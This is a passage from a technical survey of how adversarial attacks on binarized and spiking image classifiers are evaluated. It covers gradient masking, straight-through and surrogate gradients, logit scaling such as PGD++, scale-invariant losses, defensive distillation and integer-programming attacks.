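An attack run on a BNN's training code uses the straight-through estimator because attack libraries leave the derivatives to the machine-learning framework, which applies whatever backward rule the code contains. Galloway and colleagues, for example, ran attacks from two public libraries, CleverHans and Foolbox, on models that contained the estimator. Gupta and Ajanthan trained their fully binarized networks with the same estimator before applying FGSM and PGD, and one of their measurements confirms that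 the attack did not use the exact gradient. They took the sign of the gradient for 500 CIFAR-10 images and reported an average Euclidean norm of about 55. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, so practically every value had a non-zero gradient, whereas the exact gradient would have given a norm of zero.

PGD on a BNN is normally a form of BPDA already, so it has a way around the zero slope of the sign function. That slope therefore can't by itself explain the high adversarial accuracies in the literature. Either the substitute gradient was poor, something else was wrong with the attack, or the network really did resist. An evaluation that lists "BPDA with the straight-through estimator" alongside PGD may also be running the same attack twice.

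Gupta and Ajanthan ruled out shattered gradients as the cause because BNNs can be trained from scratch, and looked for vanishing gradients instead. That inference is a bit hasty, because training averages the gradient estimator's errors over many images, which an attack on one image cannot do. But their results support their conclusion for the networks they tested. They rescaled the logits without changing the estimator, and then fooled the fully binarized networks on almost every CIFAR-10 image.

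### When the clip blocks the gradient

Now suppose we put the pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 and multiply the bias by 255 to match. The input becomes (153, 127.5, 51, 25.5), the bias becomes −76.5 and the sum becomes 25.5. The neuron gives the same output as before for every image, and the smallest change that flips it is 6.375, which is the old 0.025 in the new units.

But the clipped estimator now returns zero, because 25.5 is greater than 1. FGSM and PGD therefore leave the input unchanged, however many steps PGD takes. Random restarts hardly help. With a budget of 7.65 (0.03 on the old scale), only about one random start in 1,000 brings the sum down to 1 or lower, where the unit either has flipped or passes a gradient again. An experimenter who saw only the attack's results could conclude that the unit had become robust.

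Batch normalization normally prevents such an extreme case by bringing the sums back to a moderate size before the sign function. But if the normalized sums followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of them would still lie outside the clip. Each route by which a pixel influences the logits passes through one unit per layer. If units were independent, only about 15% of the routes through five such layers would remain open, and the attacker's gradient would be a sum over only those routes.

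Rescaling the logits cannot restore gradients that the clip has set to zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge that their method has no effect in directions where the network's derivative is zero, though they say the issue did not arise in their experiments. The clip can also weaken the attacks that defenders use in adversarial training. Jia and Rinard found that ordinary PGD training did not produce verifiably robust BNNs, so they changed the rule that cancels gradients.

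### When the identity misleads

Dropping the clip and using the plain identity fixes the problem with the rescaled neuron. But the clip also helps the attacker ignore units that are too far from their thresholds to flip within the budget, and the identity loses this benefit.

The identity fails in the following example. We return to the original scale and add two more units, each with weights (−1, 1, −1, −1) and a bias of 2.4. Their sums are both 2.0, so they also output +1. The final score is the sum of the three outputs minus 2, which is 1 here, and the network chooses class A if the score is positive. We know that a step of 0.03 can flip the first unit, which would lower the score to −1.

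With the identity, the gradient of the score is the sum of the three sets of weights, (−1, 1, −1, −1), which is exactly the wrong direction. An attacker who follows it to lower the score raises the first unit's sum from 0.1 to 0.22 and lowers the other two from 2.0 to 1.88, so no unit flips. More steps don't help, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The clipped estimator blocks the gradient through the two units whose sums are far from zero and returns (1, −1, 1, 1), so the attack finds the adversarial example on the first step.

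Researchers call this gradient mismatch. It arises because the substitute predicts a smooth response where the real one is a jump. For a step of 0.03, the identity predicts that the first unit's output falls by 0.12, but the output stays at 1 until the change passes 0.025 and then drops by 2. In a deep network, the next layer's sums also move in jumps of 2, and its own substitute slopes multiply the error that reaches it from the layers above. The chain rule therefore combines one rough approximation per layer. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the reduced effectiveness of gradient attacks on BNNs to this discrete structure and looks for adversarial examples by other means.

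### The logical-AND experiment

Galloway and colleagues' logical-AND network shows how one binarized layer affects a derivative. The network had three hidden layers and a sigmoid output unit. The researchers binarized only the middle hidden layer and trained through it with the straight-through estimator. They then plotted the derivative of the output with respect to one input over the whole input square.

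Even with two units per layer, the derivative was strongly non-linear, and its shape, with sharp edges and peaks, kept changing during training. With four units in the first two layers, the derivative almost disappeared. An attack that ranks inputs by their derivative would have found two regions to try, with poor information about direction, and after that could have done no better than guess.

The AND function is a step, so a network that has learned it well should be flat away from the boundary, and a derivative that is small almost everywhere is not in itself a fault. But an attacker needs a direction, and a flat surface provides none, even a short distance from the boundary. The experiment does not establish why the derivative is small. More units give the middle layer larger sums, which may fall outside the clip if the estimator had one, but the final sigmoid may equally have saturated.

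### Better substitutes: the work on spiking networks

Most recent work on this problem concerns spiking neural networks. A spiking unit adds up its input over several time steps in a quantity called the membrane potential, and emits a 1 when the potential reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise. This is the same kind of step as in a BNN, with the same zero slope, so attackers face the same difficulty. Engineers train spiking networks with the same remedy, which they call a surrogate gradient. Percentages from spiking networks may not carry over to BNNs, because the weights are usually real-valued and the units have a memory.

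Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* that a deployed model need not contain a surrogate, because the surrogate doesn't affect the network's outputs. An attacker who extracts the model therefore has to choose one. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, varying only the surrogate. A rectangular surrogate passes the gradient within a window around the threshold and blocks it outside, much like the clipped estimator.

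| Surrogate used in the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Rectangular, width 0.5 | 27% |
| Triangular | 41% |
| Rectangular, width 1 (used in training) | 52% |
| Rectangular, width 2 | 64% |
| Arctangent | 69% |
| Adapted to the potentials | 80% |

Depending on the choice of surrogate gradient, the same network would seem to resist 73% of the attacks or 20%. The surrogate used in training gave a result between the two. There is no reason to expect it to be the best one for an attack, since it was used to improve the weights.

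The last row shows the paper's own method, which uses a bell curve as the surrogate and sets its width to the standard deviation of the membrane potentials, so a layer with widely spread potentials gets a wide window. A rule like this would also deal with the rescaled neuron, because multiplying all the sums by 255 would widen the window by the same factor.

Taking many steps makes up for much of the weakness of a poor surrogate. At the same budget, PGD succeeded on this network 99.8% of the time with the training surrogate and 100% with the adapted one. But the choice of surrogate mattered most on an adversarially trained version, which is the one someone might want to claim is robust. There, PGD succeeded 28% of the time with the training surrogate and 62% with the adapted one.

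Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, put the trade-off in mathematical form. Let $g$ be a surrogate with a total area of 1, and let $x$ be a unit's distance from its threshold. They measure how far the gradient has vanished by

$$G(x)=\int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt ,$$

the share of the surrogate's area that lies nearer to the threshold than the unit does. For the true slope of the step, $G$ is 1 at every distance above zero. For the clipped estimator, scaled to an area of 1, it is 0.1 for the original neuron and 1 for the rescaled one. A sharp surrogate is closer to the real step but makes $G$ approach 1 quickly, and a flat one does the reverse. They prove that one can keep the average of $G$ below a chosen limit by making the sharpness inversely proportional to the unit's average distance from its threshold.

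Their attack does this separately for every unit, time step and image, using running averages. They combined it with a variant of PGD that adds momentum and adjusts the step size for each pixel. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, a standard adaptive form of PGD with the training surrogate succeeded on 75% of images, while the new combination succeeded on 88%. On a network with a different type of spiking unit, the figures were 78% and 99%.

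Much of the first gain is possible without an adaptive surrogate. With the new PGD variant, a fixed arctangent surrogate reached 84% once Wang and colleagues had tuned its sharpness for the attack. A fixed rectangular surrogate, which is the closest to the one in BNN code, reached 78%, the lowest of the five shapes they tried. It rose to 87% when its width could adapt. The better optimizer helped only with a good surrogate and made no difference with the training surrogate. Even the best combination was still finding a few more adversarial examples after 1,000 steps.

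Published results disagree about which substitute gradient gives the strongest attack. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, derived gradients from how often units fire and reported that this beat the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested that method and the one by Lun and colleagues, and found both weaker than the training surrogate. They attributed the disagreement to the number of PGD steps. The earlier papers used only 10, against their 100, which made methods that raise the loss quickly at first look stronger than they were. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues also trained their networks differently and re-implemented the competing attacks, which could also explain the disagreement.

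An evaluator may not need to choose a single substitute gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes an attack that tries 16 settings of three surrogate shapes, then the identity, a rate-based gradient and a version that treats the spiking units as ReLUs. Changing the surrogate changed which test images the attack could make the network misclassify. An evaluator can count the attack on an image as successful if any of the substitutes works, and nothing in this procedure is specific to spiking networks.

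The recent paper *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes training that pushes membrane potentials away from their thresholds, and counts the sparser gradients that result as an advantage. If the weights stay the same size, a larger distance from the threshold protects the network, because the attacker has to change the input more. But rescaling can also increase the distance, and the rescaled neuron was no harder to flip even though its sum was 255 times as far from the threshold. In both cases units move out of the surrogate's window, so an attack with a fixed surrogate would fail more often whether or not the network had become more robust.

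## Large outputs that make the gradient vanish

Weight-binarized networks have no sign function between their layers, so an attacker can use the exact gradient. Yet PGD also failed against some of these networks. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights and ordinary ReLU activations, using a budget of 8/255. PGD left 26.98% accuracy on a ResNet-18 and 47.32% on a VGG-16, compared with 0.00% and 0.04% on the full-precision versions. Gupta and Ajanthan traced the failure to the last step, where the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Fully binarized networks have the same last step, so they can have this problem in addition to the one caused by the sign function.

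### How the error signal disappears

Attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

The factors $p_y-1$ and $p_i$ are the entries of the error signal, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the true label (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). When the network gives the true class a probability near 1, all these factors are close to zero, so the gradient shrinks even if the logits respond strongly to the pixels.

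Take ten classes, and suppose the true class leads each of the other nine by the same gap.

| Gap between logits | Probability of each wrong class | Error at the true class | The same error in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0064 | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ (stored as 0) | −1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0 |

Multiplying every logit by four turns a gap of 5 into a gap of 20. The predicted class stays the same for every image, but the error shrinks by a factor of about three million. Galloway and colleagues measured a ratio of roughly four between the logits of their plain BNN and those of their scaled and full-precision networks.

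FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so an error of 10⁻⁹ moves each pixel exactly as far as an error of 1. Small errors become a problem when rounding turns them into zero. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so from a logit gap of about 19 or 20 the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1 and the error at the true class becomes zero. The probabilities of the wrong classes reach zero only at a gap of about 103, or about 87 on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers, because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near zero. Beyond that gap, the whole gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image.

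Between those two points, the gradient contains directions for raising the wrong logits but none for lowering the right one. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction, and in exact arithmetic this shift cancels out because the entries of the error signal sum to zero. Once the entry for the true class is gone, the shift no longer cancels, and the attack may use its perturbation budget to raise all the logits together.

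Galloway and colleagues found a possibly related oddity when they varied the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits, while plotting the effect of an FGSM perturbation on one digit. Between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, the direction that made the BNN misclassify the digit reversed. This didn't happen with the full-precision network. Rounding could produce the reversal, but they didn't trace the cause.

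A BNN's logits are large because its weights are restricted to −1 and +1. If 512 activations of size 1 enter a logit with these weights in random order, the sum typically has a magnitude of about $\sqrt{512}$, or 23. A full-precision network often starts training with weights of around $1/\sqrt{512}$, which gives a typical sum of about 1. Training then enlarges its logits, which is presumably why the measured ratio was only four. But a full-precision network can still adjust the size of its weights, whereas a BNN needs a separate scale factor to bring its logits down.

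Ordinary networks have nearly the same problem. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a softmax-based loss averaged about one millionth at the original image, where the attack starts, and about one half at the nearest adversarial example.

### The precedent of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had already failed for this reason before Galloway and colleagues attacked BNNs. It uses the temperature softmax, which *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) defines as the ordinary softmax with every logit divided by a temperature $T$. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for each training image. An image of a seven might get 80% for seven and 20% for one. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again at the high temperature, and deploys it with $T=1$.

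During training, the second network's logits are divided by $T$ before the softmax, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger to compensate. This division is removed at deployment. Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and 482 in a distilled one. In most cases, 32-bit arithmetic rounded the probabilities of the wrong classes to zero, which made the gradient zero too.

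The attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner made this change and two minor ones to JSMA, the attack that alters a small number of pixels. The original attack had succeeded on 0.45% of images. The modified one made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a class of the attacker's choice, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the network harder to fool.

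Carlini and Wagner's later experiment with temperature is even more convincing. They trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. The success rate of standard JSMA, a weak attack, dropped rapidly as the temperature rose, but the distance to the adversarial examples found by their own $L_2$ attack was unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05.

Two of Carlini and Wagner's findings complicate this explanation. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM work, and they said they couldn't explain why. The usual version of JSMA also failed, although it uses the logits directly and so bypasses the softmax. It treats all changes in logits as equally important, even though raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on its probability. Larger logits make this error worse. Galloway and colleagues likewise attributed part of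 JSMA's poor performance on their BNN to its use of logits.

### Signs of masking

Gupta and Ajanthan began with ordinary PGD (20 steps of 2/255 from one random start), then checked a ResNet-18 for the usual signs of gradient masking. Running PGD for more steps did not make the attack more successful. Adversarial examples computed on the corresponding full-precision network fooled the BNNs more often than white-box PGD did, on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

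However, accuracy fell as the budget grew, which looks normal, so an experimenter who ran only this check would have missed the problem. Gupta and Ajanthan attributed the drop in accuracy to the random start. That makes sense, because a larger budget lets PGD start further from the original image, where the network may be less certain and the gradient usable.

Restarts exploit the same effect. Using 20 of them lowered accuracy, but only to 17.91% on the weight-binarized ResNet-18 and 38.49% on the weight-binarized VGG-16. On a fully binarized VGG-16, accuracy fell from 78.01% to 59.26%. Most published evaluations use fewer restarts, so readers could easily mistake 20 failed attempts for thorough testing.

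Gupta and Ajanthan also tried a wide range of step sizes on the ResNet-18 networks. Some worked a little better than the standard one, but none brought a BNN's accuracy to zero. A larger step size can't help where the gradient is zero.

### Choosing the scale

Their remedy is to multiply the logits by a positive number $\beta$ while computing the attack. This is temperature scaling, with $\beta=1/T$. It preserves the order of the logits, so every adversarial example it finds also fools the original network. The gradient becomes

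$$\nabla_x L(\beta)=\psi(\beta)\;\beta\;J,$$

where $\psi(\beta)$ is the error signal computed from the scaled logits and $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. The scale appears twice, with opposite effects. As $\beta$ grows, $\beta J$ grows in proportion, but the softmax saturates and $\psi$ goes to zero. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probabilities even out and $\psi$ approaches its largest size, but $\beta J$ goes to zero.

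A very small $\beta$ also gives the attack a less useful direction. All the wrong classes then have almost the same probability, so the gradient points towards an average of them rather than towards the easiest one to reach. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a defence whose logits were already too small. The defence seemed robust to ordinary PGD, and multiplying the logits by 10 restored a useful gradient. Dividing the logits by a large number is therefore not safe for every network.

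To keep the error signal from vanishing, Gupta and Ajanthan require the probability of the true class to stay at least $\rho$ below 1. Let $d$ be the number of classes and $\gamma$ the difference between the highest and lowest logits. No wrong class trails by more than $\gamma$, so

$$p_y(\beta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+(d-1)e^{-\beta\gamma}} .$$

It is enough to make the right-hand side smaller than $1-\rho$, and solving for $\beta$ gives

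$$\beta<\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

In the earlier example, with ten classes and a gap of 20, setting $\rho=0.01$ gives a bound of $\ln(891)/20$, or about 0.34. Scaling by 0.34 shrinks the gap to 6.8 and raises the error at the true class from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.01.

Gupta and Ajanthan choose $\beta$ within this range in two ways. The first, network Jacobian scaling, is meant to keep the error signal at about its original size as it passes back to the pixels. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The method averages the singular values of $J$ over 100 random test images, sets $\beta$ to the inverse of that average, and uses the bound to keep the error signal above the chosen minimum. The weight-binarized ResNet-18 had an average singular value of 35.3, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.03. The fully binarized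 one had an average of only 1.11, and scaling reduced it to 0.22. The bound must account for most of that reduction, since the inverse of 1.11 is about 0.9, which would have scaled the signal very little.

The second method, Hessian-norm scaling, chooses $\beta$ separately for each image. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss, so its norm measures how quickly the gradient changes with the pixels. If $\beta$ is too large or too small, the gradient stays close to zero around the image and the norm is small. The method tries 100 values of $\beta$ and uses the one with the largest Hessian norm for the whole attack.

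In a two-class ReLU network, for example, the Jacobian is constant over small regions, so the Hessian norm is proportional to $\beta^2 p_y(1-p_y)$. The norm is largest when $\beta g$ is about 2.4, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 20 therefore gives a $\beta$ of 0.12, and a gap of 0.1 gives a $\beta$ of 24. The rule shrinks logits that are too far apart and enlarges those that are too close together.

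The exact value of $\rho$ matters little within a broad range. For the weight-binarized ResNet-18, Jacobian scaling left 0.00% accuracy for every $\rho$ from 0.00001 to 0.2. When Gupta and Ajanthan used the bound without the Jacobian step, accuracy was 9.61% at a $\rho$ of 10⁻¹⁵, 0.04% at 10⁻⁹, and 0% at 10⁻⁵.

But scaling by an arbitrary small number can make a network look more robust than it is. Gupta and Ajanthan showed this with the CLEVER score, which uses sampled gradients to estimate how much input change a network can withstand. For the fully binarized ResNet-18, a fixed $\beta$ of 0.01 raised the score from 0.72 to 3.16, so the network looked four times as robust. Jacobian and Hessian-norm scaling lowered the score to 0.31 and 0.28.

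### Results of the scaled attack

PGD with either kind of scaling is called PGD++. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set under PGD++ with a budget of 8/255 and one random start, as Gupta and Ajanthan reported at the AAAI conference in 2022.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD++, Jacobian scaling | PGD++, Hessian-norm scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision ResNet-18 | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
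| Weight-binarized ResNet-18 | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weight-binarized VGG-16 | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fully binarized ResNet-18 | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Fully binarized VGG-16 | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

On the fully binarized VGG-16, the upper bound on robust accuracy dropped from 78.01% to 0.01% with the same network, budget and number of steps, so practically none of the apparent robustness was real. These networks were trained without adversarial examples, so the result does not cover BNNs trained to resist attack.

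The success of plain PGD varied by architecture. Without scaling, it reduced the accuracy of a fully binarized ResNet-50 to 0.49% and that of a fully binarized DenseNet-121 to 0.81%. If binary weights and activations were enough to protect a network, arranging the layers differently should not remove the protection.

Scaling also helped the one-step attack, FGSM, though less completely. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 57.55% to about 4% on the weight-binarized VGG-16 and from 79.92% to about 16% on the fully binarized VGG-16. On the fully binarized ResNet-50 it fell only from 33.16% to about 26%, although multi-step PGD could fool that network almost every time. A single step may be too crude for some BNNs, even with a good gradient.

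The largest improvements came from attacks limited by Euclidean distance. For these attacks, Gupta and Ajanthan's version of PGD uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. It left the fully binarized VGG-16 with 85.62% accuracy, and scaling reduced that to less than 1%. PGD++ was nearly as effective on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 4/255, leaving at most 2.73% accuracy on the weight-binarized networks, where plain PGD had left up to 25.71%.

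Scaling the logits also strengthened attacks on full-precision networks, cutting a ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM from 21.64% to about 6%. A comparison between a BNN and a full-precision network should therefore scale the logits of both, or it may still favour one of them.

### Losses that don't depend on the scale

An attacker can also leave out the softmax. The loss in the Carlini-Wagner attack is a difference between logits, which doesn't saturate, although its size still depends on the scale of the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this dependence by dividing one difference by another. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or logit-ratio loss, is

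$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the three largest are 20, 15 and 10, with the true class first. The loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by four gives −20/40, which is the same, and so is the gradient.

Croce and Hein developed it for full-precision networks and demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 defence that didn't use binarization. At the logits' original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 made the robustness estimate much more accurate. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) instead avoids the softmax by using gradients of differences between logits, and proves that its attack returns the same result for any positive scale.

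On Gupta and Ajanthan's weight-binarized ResNet-18, replacing cross-entropy with the logit-ratio loss, with no other change, lowered accuracy under PGD from 26.98% to 0.00%. This is good independent evidence for saturation, because the new loss changes only the error signal, not the network or its Jacobian.

The same loss was less successful elsewhere. Combined with Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, it left 8.23% accuracy on the weight-binarized VGG-16, where PGD++ left none. Such losses use only a few of the logits, while scaled cross-entropy uses all of them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that discarding the other logits is a general reason why such losses can fall short.

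Two other attacks that avoid cross-entropy also revealed the weakness of the fully binarized VGG-16. DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest class boundary and moves towards it, reduced the network's accuracy to 12.12%. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image that is already misclassified and follows the boundary, reduced it to 0.10% but took hours to run, whereas PGD++ takes little more time than PGD. Square Attack, which only queries the network, also reduced accuracy well below the level plain PGD had reached.

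### Does saturation explain every failure?

Gupta and Ajanthan concluded that vanishing gradients cause the apparent robustness of both kinds of BNN. They ruled out shattered gradients because BNNs can be trained, but this reason is weak for the fully binarized networks, where PGD++ still relies on the straight-through estimator. The success of PGD++ shows that the estimator was good enough for these attacks once the logits were better scaled, though it may still have caused errors of its own.

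Their measurements of 500 correctly classified images support the diagnosis much better for one kind of network than for the other. The norm of the gradient's sign, which is about 55.4 when no value is zero, averaged only 43.9 on the weight-binarized ResNet-18, so between 21% and 37% of the values were exactly zero. The share is 21% if the zeros came in whole images with no gradient at all, and 37% if every image had the same share of zeros. After scaling, the norm rose to its maximum. Rounding to zero would produce this pattern, and the share of zeros is consistent with PGD's earlier failure on 27% of images.

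The fully binarized ResNet-18 had almost no zero gradient values, yet scaling reduced its accuracy under FGSM from 40.84% to about 19%. Scaling must therefore have helped the attack by changing the signs of some gradient values.

With ten classes this can happen even without rounding. At the original scale, the runner-up class may account for nearly all of the wrong-class probability, so the attack follows the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the true class's. A smaller $\beta$ brings in the other classes, whose gradients may point in different directions. In a fully binarized network each of those gradients contains errors from the straight-through estimator, and combining several might average out some of the errors. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks, but it would also explain why the logit-ratio loss was only modestly effective. With that loss,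 PGD still left the fully binarized ResNet-18 with 4.57% accuracy, compared with 0.03% for PGD++.

Rounding can also corrupt a gradient without making it zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, identified both underflow and rounding errors as reasons gradient attacks overestimate robustness. The gradient is exactly zero once the gap between the two largest logits passes a threshold, but they point out that many images have smaller gaps and that underflow can't explain every failure. As a remedy, they divide the logits by this gap, so that the scaled gap is always 1.

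Yu and colleagues later derived the best scaled gap instead of fixing it at 1. They choose the $\beta$ that maximizes the main part of the gradient relative to the worst rounding error. With two classes, their formula gives a scaled gap of about 1.3, not far from the 2.4 that Hessian-norm scaling gives. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so they recompute it at every step of the attack.

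Their experiments, all on full-precision networks, show that rounding can cause large errors in measured robustness, though this seems to be uncommon. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the new loss lowered accuracy under PGD by about one to three percentage points. On one defence, neural level sets, it lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%.

Gupta and Ajanthan report that the mean size of the error signal was 0.0091 in the full-precision ResNet-18, 0.0062 in the weight-binarized one and 0.0095 in the fully binarized one. PGD fooled the full-precision network on every image, so a mean of this size doesn't stop the attack. But these averages don't settle the matter either, because a few uncertain images can dominate the mean while the error signal is zero for many others. The share of images with a zero gradient would have been more informative.

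These measurements also cover only the ResNet-18 networks, although plain PGD failed most badly on the fully binarized VGG-16. The evidence for saturation there is indirect but fairly strong. Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss reduced accuracy to 0.38%, compared with 78.01% under PGD with cross-entropy. The change of optimizer may have contributed to this drop, but tuning the step size had achieved little on the ResNet-18 networks.

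Saturation can't explain all of Galloway and colleagues' results on MNIST. Their plain BNN kept 19% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose loss doesn't go through the softmax. That result fits better with masking by the discontinuous activations than with large logits.

### Networks without large logits

Temperature scaling helps only where the logits have an unsuitable scale, and it can't restore directions in which the Jacobian is zero. Gupta and Ajanthan expect their method to work on networks with several bits per weight, but they tested only binarized ones.

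Many practical BNNs do not have this problem. Binarizing every layer hurts accuracy too much on ImageNet, so designers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scale factors to the layers between. Gupta and Ajanthan report that ImageNet BNNs built this way showed no gradient masking in their experiments. Ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely, and scaling did not improve them further. They give no figures, but the result agrees with Galloway and colleagues' finding that their scaled BNN did poorly against FGSM.

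Large outputs may also explain why plain PGD left Gupta and Ajanthan's weight-binarized VGG-16 at 47% accuracy, while an iterative attack reduced Bernhard and colleagues' weight-binarized CIFAR-10 network to 7%, the same as their full-precision one. Differences in training and in the scale of the outputs could account for the whole gap, even if neither network has any real robustness.

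## Attacks that do not use the network's gradient

An attacker can also search for adversarial examples without using any gradient, whether exact, substituted or borrowed from another network. Each unit of a fully binarized network makes one yes-or-no comparison, so on a small network a general-purpose solver can find the best change to the input within the allowed limit, or prove that no allowed change works. Larger networks need faster searches, which can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist.

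### The attack as an integer program

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) formulates the attack as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A fully binarized network fits this form exactly because its logits are constant over small regions of the input space and depend only on which units output +1.

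The program has three kinds of variables. The change to pixel $i$ is $p_i$, and these changes are all that the attacker really chooses. The weighted sum of unit $j$ in layer $l$ is $a_{l,j}$, and $h_{l,j}$ is a bit that is 1 if the unit outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. For a network with $D$ hidden layers, the solver has to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & a_{D+1,\text{target}}-a_{D+1,\text{prediction}}\\
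\text{subject to}\quad & a_{1,j}=\sum_i w_{1,i,j}\,(x_i+p_i),\\
& a_{l,j}=\sum_i w_{l,i,j}\,(2h_{l-1,i}-1)\quad\text{for } l\ge 2,\\
& L_{l,j}\,(1-h_{l,j})\;\le\; a_{l,j}\;\le\; U_{l,j}\,h_{l,j}\quad\text{for } l\le D,\\
& -\varepsilon\le p_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le x_i+p_i\le 1,\qquad h_{l,j}\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the score of the attacker's chosen class minus the score of the class the network predicts for the original image, so any positive value means an adversarial example. The first two constraints compute the weighted sums, with $2h-1$ turning each bit back into −1 or +1. The third replaces the sign function. The attacker computes $L$ and $U$, the lower and upper limits on the sum, beforehand from the image and the budget. Batch normalization only adds another linear step.

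The earlier three-unit network shows how the third constraint works. Its first unit has a sum of 0.1, the other two have opposite weights and sums of 2.0, and the attacker wants to push the score, which is the sum of the outputs minus 2, below zero. With a budget of 0.03, the first unit's sum can lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.22, so the constraint is

$$-0.02\,(1-h)\le a\le 0.22\,h .$$

Setting $h=1$ restricts the sum to between 0 and 0.22, and setting $h=0$ restricts it to between −0.02 and 0. The other two sums range from 1.88 to 2.12. Since $h=0$ requires a sum of at most 0, the bits for those two units must be 1. The solver sets the one remaining free bit to 0, finds pixel changes that produce it, and gets a score of −1. The straight-through estimator with the plain identity moved every pixel the wrong way on this network.

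When the sum is exactly zero, either bit satisfies the constraint, although the real unit outputs +1. The attacker should therefore check the resulting image by running it through the network.

If the solver finishes with a positive value, the image is vulnerable, and the solver has found the largest lead the target class can gain within the budget. If it finishes with zero or less, no change within the budget lets the target class overtake the predicted one. Khalil and colleagues used the runner-up class as the target, so an attack toward another class might still succeed. If the solver runs out of time, any attack it has found is valid, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

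### Why the solver slows down

With a budget of 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and it found the optimum for every test image. For two layers of 200 units it took 777 seconds, almost 29 times as long for twice as many bits (400 instead of 200). With larger budgets, most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds.

Khalil and colleagues attribute the slowness of solvers largely to how they handle the bits. A solver first lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on how good an attack could be. The solver then fixes bits one by one, splitting the problem in two each time, until it can discard every part that can't contain a better attack than the best found so far. If the first limit is far too high, the solver has to split many times.

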